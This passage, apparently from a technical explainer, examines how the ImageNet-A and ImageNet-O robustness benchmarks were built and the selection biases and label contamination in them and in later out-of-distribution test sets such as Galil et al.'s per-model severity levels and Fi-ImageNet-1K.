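About one in a thousand of the downloaded photographs ended up in the dataset. Hendrycks and colleagues say they could have chosen hundreds more from the shortlist, so this fraction isn't an error rate.

The 15% rule limits the confidence in the *correct* class and sets no minimum for the wrong one. If the correct class gets 10%, the other 90% may all go to one wrong class or spread over dozens, and the photograph qualifies either way. *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2021) describes the rule as if it deleted images misclassified with low confidence, but the original procedure has no such step. In its examples, ResNeXt-50, a relative of ResNet-50, labelled a stingray "volcano"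 with 87.8% confidence but a garter snake "stone wall" with only 32.2%. A detector that flags predictions below 50% confidence would have caught the snake. Low accuracy on ImageNet-A therefore doesn't show that classifiers are confidently wrong, although some of its images do produce very confident errors.

### How the errors carried over to other classifiers

Images that fooled only ResNet-50 would be of limited interest, so Hendrycks and colleagues tested networks that had played no part in the filtering. Basart says the errors "transfer" if an unseen model does not do significantly better, on average, than the model used as the filter. The table gives some of the results published between 2019 and 2021. Guessing would give 0.5% accuracy on ImageNet-A. For ImageNet-O, AUPR is calculated with unknown images as positives and the MSP as the score, and its chance level is 16.67%.

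| Network | ImageNet-A accuracy | ImageNet-O AUPR |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 1.8% | 15.4% |
| VGG-16 | 2.6% | 16.6% |
| DenseNet-121 | 2.2% | 16.1% |
| ResNet-50 (newly trained) | 2.2% | 16.2% |
| ResNet-152 | 6.1% | 18.0% |
| ResNeXt-101 (32×8d) | 10.2% | 20.5% |
| Res2Net-152 | 22.4% | 23.9% |
| DeiT-base | 28.2% | 24.8% |

Hendrycks and colleagues trained the ResNet-50 in the table from scratch and did not use it to filter the images. Its accuracy of 2.17% shows that the errors don't depend on one particular set of learned weights. Li and colleagues tested a standard pretrained ResNet-50, which got 0.00%, about what one would expect from the way the images were selected. Critics object that such a set is biased against the network that filtered it. By comparison, ordinary classifiers usually get more than 90% of normal ImageNet photographs from these 200 classes right.

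An AUPR of 16.2% means that the ranking was close to random. It could have been a good deal worse. If every unknown image had more confidence than every known one, a detector would flag the k-th unknown image only after all 10,000 known ones, and the AUPR would be

$$\frac{1}{2{,}000}\sum_{k=1}^{2{,}000}\frac{k}{10{,}000+k}\approx 8.8\%$$

ResNet-50's score is closer to chance than to this minimum, even though the filter selected for high confidence. This is probably because known images also tend to get high confidence, so the selected images have confidences similar to those of known images, not higher. A confidence threshold still can't reliably separate the two groups, which is a problem for an operator who relies on one.

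By Basart's definition, the errors transferred almost completely to older networks, including AlexNet, which is much weaker than ResNet-50. By contrast, Basart reports that the most widely used filter for text datasets produces examples that do not transfer to weaker models. The ImageNet-A errors transferred much less completely to newer image networks. ResNet-50 did far worse on ImageNet-A than Res2Net-152, a ResNet with redesigned internal blocks, and DeiT-base, a transformer (a type of network that divides an image into patches and relates them to one another).

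Hendrycks and colleagues note that results improved more slowly on ImageNet-O than on ImageNet-A. From ResNet-50 to DeiT-base, accuracy on ImageNet-A rose by 26 percentage points, while AUPR on ImageNet-O rose by less than 9. The two measures have different scales and chance levels, so these gains are only roughly comparable. Still, the best detector in the table scored only about eight points above guessing, and none of three other methods substantially improved on the MSP.

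A design change can raise accuracy much more on hard images than on ordinary ones. Hendrycks and colleagues added Squeeze-and-Excitation, a module meant to help a network combine information from distant parts of an image, to a ResNeXt-101. Accuracy on ordinary images from the 200 classes rose by less than one percentage point. According to Li and colleagues' figures, accuracy on ImageNet-A rose from 5.9% to 14.2%. On ImageNet-O, the same module raised the AUPR of ResNet-152 only from 18.0% to 18.7%.

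### Augmentation and extra data

Perhaps the networks simply needed better training. Hendrycks and colleagues tested this with data augmentation, which alters the training images so that a network learns from more varied ones. They kept the ResNet-50 design fixed, with 2.17% as the baseline:

| Training method | What it does | ImageNet-A accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | Trains on images with computed perturbations | 1.7% |
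| Style transfer | Replaces textures with those of artworks | 2.3% |
| AugMix | Blends several altered versions of an image | 3.8% |
| Cutout | Covers part of each image | 4.4% |
| MoEx | Swaps feature statistics between images | 5.5% |
| Mixup | Averages two images and their labels | 6.6% |
| CutMix | Pastes part of one image into another | 7.3% |

The best method gained about five percentage points, and Basart reports that augmentation hardly helped on ImageNet-O either. The effect of adversarial training depends on the method. Adversarial training lowered the accuracy of ResNet-50 here, but Li and colleagues report a gain with AdvProp, which uses perturbed images only as additional training examples. It raised the accuracy of EfficientNet-B7, a much stronger network, from 38.1% to 44.7%.

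Extra data helped only when there was a lot of it and it was relevant. A ResNet-50 trained first to recognise scenes in another dataset, Places365, and then on ImageNet-1K got 1.56% accuracy on ImageNet-A and an AUPR of 14.88% on ImageNet-O, which is below chance. Hendrycks and colleagues also trained a network on 80% of ImageNet-A and tested it on the remaining 20%, but it got less than 2% right. Six thousand hard examples were apparently too few, or too varied, for the network to learn anything general. The limit of 15 images per confusion would make such learning harder, because it removes examples of the most common mistakes.

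Pre-training on ImageNet-21K, which has about ten times as many images as ImageNet-1K, had a larger effect. Accuracy on ImageNet-A rose to 11.41%, and AUPR on ImageNet-O rose from 16.20% to 21.86%. The ImageNet-O gain is suspect because the ImageNet-O photographs come from ImageNet-21K, so the network had already trained on test images. The gain is surprisingly small given that overlap. After pre-training, the network trained again on ImageNet-1K alone and had no outputs for the other classes, so seeing an object in training was evidently not enough to make the network less confident when it classified that object later.

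### Patterns in the errors

While building the datasets, Hendrycks and colleagues viewed tens of thousands of candidate images and kept seeing several kinds of mistakes. They illustrate these with examples from ImageNet-A and suggest that some may also explain the results on ImageNet-O.

Many errors involve the background. Training associates a whole image with a label, so anything that often appears beside an object can become evidence for it. Classifiers associate wood with nails, snow with shovels, and hummingbird feeders with hummingbirds. Leafy branches are enough for a classifier to predict "white-headed capuchin", a monkey.

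Colour and texture can also outweigh shape. A dragonfly with black and white markings got the label "skunk". ResNet-50 labelled another image "banana" with high confidence but classified it correctly after its colour was changed. The second example is better evidence because only the colour changed, though it is still a single image.

Other errors came from applying labels too broadly. Classifiers labelled shadows "sundial", and confused tricycles with bicycles and digital clocks with calculators. They could also name an object whose essential parts were missing. One network labelled a candle "jack-o'-lantern" with 99.94% confidence, although the picture contained no pumpkin or carved face. Predictions could also be unstable. The labels for different pictures of a swimming alligator included cliff, lynx and fox squirrel.

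These observations come from images that had already fooled ResNet-50, so they don't show how common each pattern is. They also don't prove what caused each mistake. If a classifier mislabels a photograph of a shovel in snow, the background, texture or shape could be responsible. Finding out which requires changing one of them while keeping the others the same.

### How much of the difficulty is background, size and framing?

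Basart describes sample images from the two datasets as simple for humans but hard for models. Li and colleagues suspected that much of the difficulty had to do with where the object was and how much of the picture it filled. They noticed that foxes appeared smaller in ImageNet-A than in ImageNet, and that some stingrays lay on the shore instead of swimming. They applied Grad-CAM, a method that highlights the regions of an image that contributed most to a label, to 100 random ImageNet-A photographs. In about 70% of the misclassified ones, the highlighted regions did not overlap the object.

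For a more direct test, ten volunteers drew a box around the object in each photograph, and Li and colleagues classified only the contents of the box. They dropped 127 images, some of which had been mislabelled. One "ambulance" picture contained no ambulance, and the "cucumber" slices in another were eyeshades. The remaining 7,373 gave these results:

| Network | Whole photograph | Object cropped |
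|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.0% | 25.2% |
| ResNeXt-50 | 4.8% | 29.4% |
| ResNeXt-101 | 5.9% | 34.8% |
| EfficientNet-B7 | 38.1% | 49.3% |
| EfficientNet-B7 with AdvProp | 44.7% | 59.6% |

The ResNet-50 row exaggerates the effect. The set includes only photographs that ResNet-50 misclassified, so almost any change to the images could only raise its accuracy. The other networks were not used to select the photographs and still gained between 11 and 29 percentage points, which is better evidence that the surroundings matter.

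Cropping removes the background, but it also enlarges the object, because the network resizes every input to the same dimensions. Li and colleagues tried to separate the two effects by feeding ResNet-50 smaller inputs, so that a cropped object stayed near its original size. Accuracy was then 16.9% instead of 25.2%. They attribute the first 16.9 points to removing the background and the other 8.2 to enlargement. The division is approximate because they could use only a few fixed input sizes. In a 112-pixel input, an object 107 pixels wide stayed almost the same size, but one 60 pixels wide nearly doubled. Some of the gain they credit to removing the background therefore comes from enlargement.

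Input size matters most for small objects. Among 868 photographs in which the object's longer side took up between a sixteenth and an eighth of the input, doubling the input size raised accuracy from 7.6% to 27.5%.

*Characterizing and Improving the Robustness of Self-Supervised Learning through Background Augmentations* (2021) found a smaller role for the background. In its test for misleading backgrounds, the accuracy of an ordinary ResNet-50 on ImageNet-A rose by only 2.8 percentage points. Both experiments found that the background matters, but the size of its effect depends on how the experiment handles it.

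The volunteers in Li and colleagues' experiment already knew what the object was and where it was. A classifier in use doesn't have this information, so Li and colleagues also trained object detectors, which propose boxes and classify their contents, on ImageNet images with marked boxes. With ResNeXt-101 as the underlying network, the detector's accuracy was 22.3%, compared with 7.4% for the plain classifier at the same input resolution. With ResNet-50 the gain was smaller, from 3.9% to 10.2%. For at least some networks, automatic detection can therefore provide much of the benefit of cropping without a person's help.

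Taesiri, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) studied framing more broadly in *ImageNet-Hard*. Enlarging each ImageNet-A photograph and keeping only its centre raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 0.09% to 14.58%, because the objects tend to be in the middle. Among nine crop positions, the centre beat the worst by about 25 percentage points on ImageNet-A, whereas the gap was between one and five points on most of the other datasets. The original ten-crop filter could miss photographs that are classified correctly when enlarged, because ten-crop schemes usually shift the frame without zooming in.

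A network can therefore score higher on ImageNet-A by using the centre of the picture better, without getting better at recognising unusual objects. ViT-B/32, a transformer, scored 9.6% with standard framing and 24.7% after a zoom to the centre. Taesiri and colleagues point out that this was competitive with the 24.1% scored by a transformer specially trained for robustness.

They also gave each network many framings of the same photograph and counted the answer as correct if any framing produced the right label. With 324 framings, ResNet-50 reached 66.7%, but guessing a different class each time would reach 100%, because ImageNet-A has only 200 classes. A version with the 36 most useful framings is more informative, since guessing gives at most 18%. ResNet-50 reached 55.7% on it and ViT-B/32 reached 68.4%. All these scores are upper limits rather than achievable accuracies, because picking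 the right framing requires knowing the right answer.

The gains can almost disappear when the network doesn't have access to the correct label. Taesiri and colleagues used MEMO, a method that adjusts a network to each test image so that it labels 16 altered copies of the image more confidently and consistently. When the copies were made by random zooming, ResNet-50's accuracy rose from 0.00% to only 1.31%.

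Framing doesn't explain all of the errors. Li and colleagues made a harder set, ImageNet-A-Plus, by leaving out photographs with very small objects and cropping the rest so that the object filled about as much of the picture as in ImageNet. They also removed any photograph whose object ResNet-50 could recognise after cropping. The strongest network they tested, EfficientNet-B7 with AdvProp, got 49.6% of the remaining 3,286 images right. Two people tested on 600 of these images got 79.5% and 76.7%. This is a small sample, and both had passed a qualifying test that two others failed. But for 553 of the 600 images, at least one of them recognised the object, so most of the pictures were recognisable. With the background cropped out, the remaining difficulties include odd poses, partly hidden objects and unusual shapes, which are closer to what Hendrycks and colleagues set out to test.

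### ImageNet-A as models improved

Later models scored much higher on ImageNet-A than those of 2019. Li and colleagues cite 83.7% in 2020 for EfficientNet-L2, a larger network trained with a great deal of data beyond ImageNet. In Taesiri and colleagues' tests, CLIP ViT-L/14, a large version of CLIP, got 71.3% with a single standard crop. Given the 36 most useful framings, it labelled 97.2% of the photographs correctly in at least one of them, but choosing the right framing for a photograph required knowing its correct label.

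Some of this progress may come from training on the test images or near-copies of them, which can improve a model's results without making it more robust. Li and colleagues warn that training data from the internet may have a similar origin to ImageNet-A, whose photographs came from public websites.

Researchers still use the dataset to compare methods. *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (2026) includes it among 15 image classification datasets as a challenging set of natural adversarial examples. The figures of around 2% come from networks trained only on ImageNet-1K, most of them convolutional designs from before 2020, so they are a poor guide to how a current model trained on far more data would perform.

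## Selecting hard images without relying on one classifier

Choosing test images by a classifier's mistakes lowers that classifier's score even though the classifier hasn't changed. The nine made-up images from the first section show how large this effect can be. The four unknown images had confidences of 0.97, 0.92, 0.70 and 0.40, and the AUROC was 60%. Suppose a tester makes the test harder by keeping only the unknown images that score at least 0.90. The two that remain form ten pairs with the five known images. The known image at 0.99 scores higher than both, the one at 0.95 scores higher than one, and the other three score higher than neither. The AUROC therefore falls to 3/10, or 30%, and FPR@95 rises from 75% to 100%.

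Suppose a second classifier gives the known images the same confidences but makes its mistakes on different unknown images. It gives 0.70 and 0.40 to the two images the tester kept, and 0.97 and 0.92 to the two the tester threw away. Its AUROC on all nine images is also 60%, but on the filtered test it gets 9 of the 10 pairs right, an AUROC of 90%. The filtered test shows a gap of 60 percentage points between two classifiers that are equally good on the full set.

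Real classifiers share many of their mistakes, which narrows the gap between their scores. If the second classifier had also been most confident on the two images the tester kept, both would have scored 30%. The bias against the filtering model therefore depends on how many of its errors other classifiers don't share.

### Evidence from language models

Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, measured the effect on language tasks. They filtered the test data of four datasets with AFLite, which trains many simple classifiers on a model's internal representations and removes the examples that enough of them get right. They repeated the filtering with 18 models and tested all 18 on each filtered set.

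Stronger filters generally made the test harder for every model. On MNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering. After filtering with the strongest model, none scored above 45%. But filtering put the model used as the filter at the greatest disadvantage. Every model dropped several places in the ranking when it was the filter, except the weakest models, which were already ranked too low to drop that far. No model rose.

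The order of the other models also changed from one filter to the next. Phang and colleagues suggest that filtered data may be a poor basis for comparing models, or that the scores may have been so close to chance that a few examples were enough to make two models swap places. The second possibility is also a reason for caution with ImageNet-O, because most of the older networks that Hendrycks and colleagues tested were within two points of the chance AUPR. *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?* (2026) cites a similar result by Zheng and Yang, who selected benchmark questions by how differently they worked for different model families. Near-tied models swapped places more often with these questions than with random selections of similar difficulty, but the overall ranking stayed much the same.

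Phang and colleagues also found that stronger filters kept more of the examples that human annotators had disagreed on. They could not tell whether these examples were difficult, ambiguous or mislabelled, because a model gets all three kinds wrong. Similarly, ImageNet-O's confidence filter tends to keep any known objects left in the pool.

Filtering with several models would spread the disadvantage among them, although Phang and colleagues note that it takes more resources and would still favour disputed examples. Tests for multimodal models, which take both text and images, now use this approach. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) kept a question only if at least one model on a panel had got it wrong. They warn that the result is not a uniform sample of everyday questions, but 16 of the 18 models they then tested were released after they had finished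 collecting the questions.

### Is ImageNet-O unfair to ResNet-50?

Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023), in *A Framework for Benchmarking Class-Out-of-Distribution Detection and Its Application to ImageNet*, call ImageNet-O "strongly biased" because its creators judged how hard an image was by ResNet-50's softmax confidence. Galil et al. tested 525 publicly available ImageNet-1K classifiers. ResNet-50 had the lowest AUROC on ImageNet-O, and many of the others did quite well.

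This seems to conflict with the transfer results of Hendrycks and colleagues, in which AlexNet, SqueezeNet, ResNet-18, ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121 all had a slightly lower AUPR than ResNet-50. One likely reason is that Hendrycks and colleagues tested a newly trained ResNet-50, not the one that selected the images. Galil and colleagues took their ResNet-50 from a public library, and it may well have had the same weights as the one that selected the images.

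The two papers also use different measures, and AUPR and AUROC can put the same two networks in opposite orders. Suppose a test has four known images and two unknown ones, sorted from lowest confidence to highest, with unknown images as the positives:

| | Positions of the unknown images | AUPR | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 1 and 6 | 67% | 50% |
| Network B | 2 and 3 | 58% | 75% |

Ranking an unknown image first raises network A's AUPR a lot, while ranking another last lowers its AUROC, which counts every pair equally. A reader therefore can't infer the AUROC from an AUPR close to chance.

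The two findings are compatible. ImageNet-O exaggerates the weakness of the network used to filter it, but it was also hard for other networks of the time. It is not especially hard for newer ones. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) tested eight networks on 11 established sets of unknown images, using the best of 21 detectors in each case. By FPR@95, ImageNet-O was the second hardest set for a ResNet-50, but fifth to seventh hardest for the seven larger networks. The filter may not explain all of this difference, because the ResNet-50 was also the only network trained on ImageNet-1K alone.

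### A separate test for every model

To avoid relying on one classifier, Galil and colleagues select hard classes separately for each model. They start with the classes of ImageNet-21K and remove those the models were trained on, along with any class above or below a trained one in the hierarchy. They also remove classes that usually share a picture with a trained one, such as pool tables, which tend to appear with pool balls. After dropping classes with fewer than 200 images, they draw 200 at random from each remaining class, use 150 to estimate how hard the class is, and set aside 50 for the test.

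The severity of an unknown class c, for a model f with a confidence score κ, is the mean score of its 150 estimation images:

$$s(c) = \frac{1}{150}\sum_{x \in \text{est}(c)} \kappa(x \mid f)$$

An unknown class with a high mean confidence is hard to separate from known ones. Galil and colleagues sort the unknown classes by mean confidence and slide a window of 1,000 classes along the list, one class at a time, so that each group has as many classes as ImageNet-1K. They take 11 of these groups, one at every tenth percentile from 0 to 100, as severity levels 0 to 10. If there were 11,000 unknown classes, for example, level 0 would hold the 1,000 classes with the lowest mean confidence, level 5 would hold classes 5,001 to 6,000, and level 10 would hold the 1,000 with the highest. Each level is tested with the 50 held-out images per class, or 50,000 in total, to match the 50,000 known images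 in the ImageNet-1K validation set.

Holding out the test images removes much of the selection effect. In the nine-image example, the tester kept images because of their own high scores. Here an image enters level 10 because *other* images of its class had high scores, so its own score may be high or low. Some bias remains, because a class can reach level 10 partly through luck in its 150 estimation images. This luck is limited because confidence lies between 0 and 1, so its standard deviation can't exceed 0.5, and the standard error of a mean over 150 images is at most 0.5/√150, or about 0.04.

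### Results from 525 models

AUROC fell for every model as severity increased and was close to chance at level 10. That level consists of the classes, out of many thousands, on which a model is most confident, so the low score is partly a consequence of how the level was built and doesn't mean that the models are useless at detecting unknown objects. Any known objects missed when classes were removed would also tend to end up there.

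Some of the classes at the top are hard for people too. ImageNet-1K has a class for the monarch butterfly but not for the viceroy, which looks almost the same except for an extra black line across its hindwing. All 525 models labelled more than half of the viceroy photographs "monarch". Galil and colleagues keep such pairs by default because an expert can tell them apart, but their software lets users remove them. Users can also remove manufactured objects that look alike but have different uses, such as cue balls and ping-pong balls. Someone sorting holiday photographs might want to exclude the viceroy, while someone counting butterfly species would need to keep it.

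The viceroy is an exception because it is hard for every model. Most unknown classes appeared at each of the 11 difficulty levels for at least one model, so a class that is among the hardest for one network can be among the easiest for another. This is Galil and colleagues' best evidence against using one network to decide which images are hard.

ViT-L/32-384, a large transformer, did best at every level, but transformers didn't do well in general. Only some training recipes produced strong ones, even with similar amounts of training data. Across all models, accuracy on known classes was the best predictor of detection, with a rank correlation of 0.60–0.73 at levels 0 to 8. Among the most accurate fifth of models, it fell to 0.34–0.43. For those models, a better predictor was how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones on known images, with correlations of 0.54–0.77. Accuracy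 is useful for ruling out weak models but less useful for choosing among strong ones.

Splitting the test into levels also revealed differences between training methods that a single hard set would hide. Knowledge distillation, which trains a network to reproduce the outputs of another network, helped the most at most levels above 3. Pre-training on ImageNet-21K helped more at levels 0 to 3, but as with ImageNet-O, this result calls for caution because the pre-trained networks had already seen the unknown classes. Adversarial training made little difference.

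The best version of CLIP had a higher average AUROC than 96% of the other models, but at level 10 it was below the median. Galil and colleagues suggest, without testing this directly, that CLIP did worse there because it uses class names. "Viceroy butterfly" and "monarch butterfly" share a word, so CLIP may treat the two butterflies as similar even when they look different.

They also conclude that a few levels are usually enough for choosing a model, because the rankings are similar across levels. This is true in the middle of the range, where the ranking at level 5 has a correlation above 0.9 with the rankings at levels 1 to 8. It is much less true at the top, where the ranking at level 10 has a correlation of 0.58 with level 5 and only 0.38 with level 0. An operator worried about near-identical objects should therefore look at level 10 itself.

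### The selection effect on scores

Filtering by one score also puts that score at a disadvantage. If a tester collects images on which the MSP fails, another score can look better only because it fails on different images. Galil and colleagues therefore rebuilt the test for each combination of model and score. ODIN, which Liang and colleagues introduced, uses a temperature and slightly changes the image. It improved most models but made some worse. Using the largest logit without softmax made most models worse, but it improved ViT-L/32-384 by 10.6% and gave the best result in the study.

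The gains also varied by severity level. With ViT-L/32-384, ODIN improved AUROC by 0.4% at level 0 and by 9% at level 10, but with some other models it helped less as severity rose. Entropy, which measures how evenly the probabilities are spread, improved on the MSP in most cases. So did MC dropout, which averages 30 predictions made with parts of the network randomly switched off. Most of MC dropout's gain came from its use of entropy rather than from the repeated predictions.

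Hendrycks and colleagues selected ImageNet-O's images using the MSP, a bias that should have given other scores an advantage. This makes it more informative that the largest logit did slightly worse than the MSP when they tested both on more than ten networks. The advantage may have been small, though, because they had not used these networks to filter the images.

### Comparing models that took different tests

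If each model has its own test, it isn't obvious that their results can be compared. Galil and colleagues argue that a comparison should use what is hardest for each model, much as one might test a fish on climbing trees and a monkey on swimming. They also give a more formal argument for level 10. Let Z be the hardest group of classes for model A, and K the hardest group for model B. Suppose A does better on Z than B does on K. Since Z is A's hardest group, A must do at least as well on K as on Z. Therefore

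$$\text{AUROC}(A, K) \ge \text{AUROC}(A, Z) > \text{AUROC}(B, K)$$

and A is better than B on the same classes, K. A mirror-image argument applies to level 0.

The argument depends on the group with the highest mean confidence also having the lowest AUROC, which isn't always true. Suppose every known image has a confidence of 0.90. In one unknown class, half the images score 1.00 and half score 0.50, so the mean is 0.75 and the AUROC is 50%. In another, every image scores 0.85, so the mean is higher, but the AUROC is 100% because every known image still scores above every unknown one. Averaging over 1,000 classes makes such extreme cases less likely but doesn't rule them out.

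Even if the assumption holds, we can conclude only that A is better on the classes that are hardest for B. B could still be far ahead on Z, the classes that are hardest for A. There is no such argument for levels 1 to 9, so two models with the same AUROC at level 5 have done equally well on different classes.

Separate tests are useful for measuring how each model's performance declines as the unknown objects get harder. But an operator choosing between two models for the same camera needs a common test, because the same unknown objects will appear in front of the camera whichever model is installed. Preferably, the test images should be selected without using either model.

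### Starting from human mistakes: Fi-ImageNet-1K

People's mistakes are another source of hard images. In September 2026, Rozumnyi and colleagues introduced Fi-ImageNet-1K, a set of unknown images taken from the ImageNet-1K validation set, which most tests use as their *known* images. An earlier project, ReImageNet, had relabelled all 50,000 validation images and left 2,597 without a confirmed class. Its annotators marked 474 of these as belonging to no ImageNet-1K class and the other 2,123 as uncertain, but did not say what the images showed.

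Rozumnyi and colleagues gave their own annotators five kinds of evidence about each image:

- a description by the language model GPT-5.4, which could either choose an ImageNet-1K class or name something else
- the results of a reverse image search, which might find the original photograph and its caption
- the original ImageNet label
- the ImageNet-1K classes that a vision-language model ranked closest to the image
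- the classes that ReImageNet's annotators had often chosen when they corrected that original label

One image labeled "electric ray" showed a Denison barb, a small freshwater fish. The annotators had to compare it with the trained classes on the last two lists before accepting it as unknown.

Two annotators who knew the full class list first judged each image independently. They called it unknown only if they could name the object and saw nothing from any trained class anywhere in the picture. Rozumnyi and colleagues accepted the verdicts that matched. A third annotator then joined the first two to review the disputed images, and any image on which the three could not all agree counted as ambiguous.

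| ReImageNet's mark | Images | Unknown | Known | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ImageNet-1K class | 474 | 205 (43%) | 197 (42%) | 72 (15%) |
| Uncertain | 2,123 | 450 (21%) | 765 (36%) | 908 (43%) |
| Total | 2,597 | 655 (25%) | 962 (37%) | 980 (38%) |

The test set consists of the 655 unknown images, which show 522 different kinds of object. ReImageNet's annotators had said that none of the 474 images in the first row belonged to a trained class, but 42% of them turned out to contain a known object. A test set built from a single round of labelling may therefore include many images of known objects.

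### How precise is a test with 655 images?

The set is small, so chance could affect the results. For a fixed model, detector and threshold, each unknown image is either accepted or rejected. If the true FPR@95 is p, the standard error with n images is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} \le \frac{1}{2\sqrt{655}} \approx 1.95 \text{ percentage points}$$

The bound holds because p(1 − p) is never more than 0.25. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, which is less than 3.9 points. This margin is much smaller than the 16.8 points that separate Fi-ImageNet-1K from the next hardest set for EVA02-L, the most accurate classifier in the study. But for each of the eight main networks, the best two detectors differ by less than three points, which is within the margin, so the set is better for showing that a task is hard than for identifying the best detector.

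To check the formula, Rozumnyi and colleagues drew 1,000 random subsets of 655 images from each of 14 other test sets. With EVA02-L, the standard deviation of FPR@95 was below two points for every set, and the average over the subsets nearly matched the full-set result.

The margin of 3.9 points covers only sampling error, not mistakes by the annotators. It is calculated as if the 655 images were independent samples from a larger population, but they are all the images that passed the annotation, and no larger pool exists to compare them with.

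### The selection effect of human errors

Fi-ImageNet-1K does not rely on a single network to select images, so it avoids the particular bias of ImageNet-O. Its images were also collected in the same way as those of known objects, which reduces differences in style and picture quality, although Rozumnyi and colleagues acknowledge that some may remain.

But the images are still a selected group. Each got into ImageNet because workers wrongly confirmed that it showed the labelled class, so many are near misses. The annotators marked 54.7% of the images as fine-grained, meaning that the object is closely related to the class on the original label, such as a tayra labelled "weasel" or a concert tuba labelled "French horn". Animals make up 58% of the set. The set also includes looser associations, such as a cloudy sky labelled "wool". If an operator's camera mostly photographs unknown objects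 that look nothing like the trained classes, the error rate will probably be much lower than this set suggests.

Leaving out the 980 ambiguous images also favours objects that a search engine or GPT-5.4 can help to identify, because an image could enter the set only if the annotators could name its object. People made the final decision, but some of their evidence came from models.

The classifiers may also have learned the same mistakes. ImageNet's training images went through the same process as its validation images, so they probably contain similar errors. If some of the training pictures labelled "weasel" show tayras, a network that confidently labels a tayra "weasel" is reproducing an error in its training labels. A high error rate on Fi-ImageNet-1K could then come partly from the training labels, not only from a weakness in the detector.

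## Checking that the images show no known object

A test set of unknown objects counts a classifier's confident prediction as an error, but the prediction may be correct if the image shows a known object. Yang and colleagues found that ImageNet-O contains photographs from a class called "pastry dough", although "dough" is one of the 1,000 trained classes. A classifier that labels such a photograph "dough" with 99% confidence is correct, but the test marks it wrong.

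### Two kinds of contamination

*In or Out?*, by Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, counts an image as unknown only if it contains no object from a trained class, even in the background. The paper distinguishes two ways test sets break this rule.

In categorical contamination, a class in the test set overlaps a trained class. Places, a test set of scene photographs, includes the classes "hayfield" and "cornfield", which overlap the ImageNet-1K classes for hay and corn. Its "underwater" pictures mostly show coral reefs and scuba divers, which are also trained classes. Fungi are the largest group in Species, a set of wildlife photographs, and most of these fungi fit the trained class "mushroom".

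Some overlaps with trained classes are hard to find from the labels alone. ImageNet-21K has a class called "police dog" that mostly shows German shepherds, which are a trained class. WordNet doesn't list "police dog" as a parent or child of any other dog class, so a program that uses the hierarchy to remove overlaps would keep it.

In incidental contamination, the class is new but a photograph also shows something known. A picture of a table knife may include a plate, and a picture of the sky may include a plane. Images in the "striped" category of Textures, a set of patterned surfaces, often show zebra stripes. No rule about classes can prevent this, because the problem is in the individual photograph.

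The background rule is strict, and some operators would disagree with it. Suppose a photograph shows a large flying fox, which is a bat and counts as an unknown animal, with some oranges behind it. Under the rule, the image is known because of the oranges, but someone looking for new animals would want the detector to flag it. Leaving such photographs out of the test avoids the disagreement.

### How much contamination there is

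Bitterwolf and colleagues took 400 random images from each of the commonly used test sets and checked them by hand for known objects. They left out unclear images, which made up at most 6.7% of any sample.

| Test set | Source of the images | Share showing a known object |
|---|---|---|
| Places | Photographs of scenes | 59.5% |
| Species | Wildlife photographs | 57.0% |
| SSB-easy | ImageNet-21K | 53.4% |
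| SSB-hard | ImageNet-21K | 41.6% |
| COOD (Galil and colleagues' test set) | ImageNet-21K | 38.2% |
| ImageNet-1K-OOD | ImageNet-21K | 32.1% |
| 360OpenSet | Classes from the 2010 ImageNet competition | 26.9% |
| Textures | Photographs of patterns | 25.6% |
| ImageNet-O | ImageNet-21K | 20.2% |
| OpenImage-O | Open Images, checked by human labellers | 4.9% |
| iNaturalist plants | 110 plant species | 2.5% |

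ImageNet-O is the cleanest of the five sets drawn from ImageNet-21K, even though its confidence filter tends to keep images of known objects. The graduate students who selected the final photographs probably removed many of these images. Galil and colleagues relied on rules about classes instead, and 38.2% of the sampled images still showed a known object.

Zhang and colleagues chose SSB-hard as one of their two "near" sets for ImageNet because existing detectors did badly on both. But about four in ten images in SSB-hard show a known object, so some of its difficulty must come from detectors correctly accepting those images.

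### How known objects penalise better classifiers

Contamination raises error rates most for classifiers that are good at recognising things, which makes it a bigger problem than if it affected every detector equally. Bitterwolf and colleagues illustrate this with a vision transformer (ViT) and the weaker ResNet-50, scoring images by MSP. Both networks accept 95% of known images at a confidence threshold of 38%.

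One photograph from a supposedly unknown class shows an empty desert road with a pole beside it, and "pole" is one of the trained classes. The ViT identifies the pole with confidence above the threshold, so the test records an error. ResNet-50 has low confidence in every class, so the test records a correct rejection of an unknown image. In the photograph of the flying fox, the ViT labels the oranges correctly, and the test again records an error. ResNet-50 gives the wrong label, "squirrel monkey", but its confidence is low enough that the test records a success.

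In the second case, ResNet-50's result should count as a success if the goal is to catch wrong answers, because "squirrel monkey" is wrong and the detector rejected it. If the goal is to detect new classes, the result should not count as a success under the background rule. The ViT's result should not count as an error under either goal.

A short formula shows the size of the effect. Let c be the share of images in the test set that show a known object, a the share of those images that the detector accepts, and f the share of truly unknown images that it accepts. The error rate that the test reports is

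$$\text{reported FPR} = c\,a + (1-c)\,f$$

Suppose c is 20% and two detectors both accept 20% of truly unknown images. If the first accepts 90% of the known objects in the set and the second only 50%, their reported rates are 34% and 26%. The first detector looks eight percentage points worse because its classifier recognises more of the known objects.

Bitterwolf and colleagues measured the effect on real detectors by comparing results on each sample of 400 images with results on the images left after they removed those showing known objects and the unclear cases. The table gives FPR@95 for a ViT with two scores. The Mahalanobis score measures how far an image's internal representation is from the average for the nearest trained class.

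| Test set | Score | Before cleaning | After cleaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places | MSP | 59.5% | 39.9% |
| Places | Mahalanobis | 58.3% | 32.0% |
| Species | MSP | 66.2% | 40.7% |
| Species | Mahalanobis | 49.5% | 16.3% |

On Places, the two scores were almost equal before cleaning and eight points apart afterwards, because contamination had hidden most of the difference. On Species, known objects accounted for more than 85% of one strong detector's apparent errors.

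Results on ImageNet-O changed less, as expected from its lower contamination. With a version of the ViT that takes larger images, FPR@95 fell from 63.0% to 58.3% for the MSP and from 35.2% to 29.1% for the Mahalanobis score. For this network, then, most of the errors on ImageNet-O were real.

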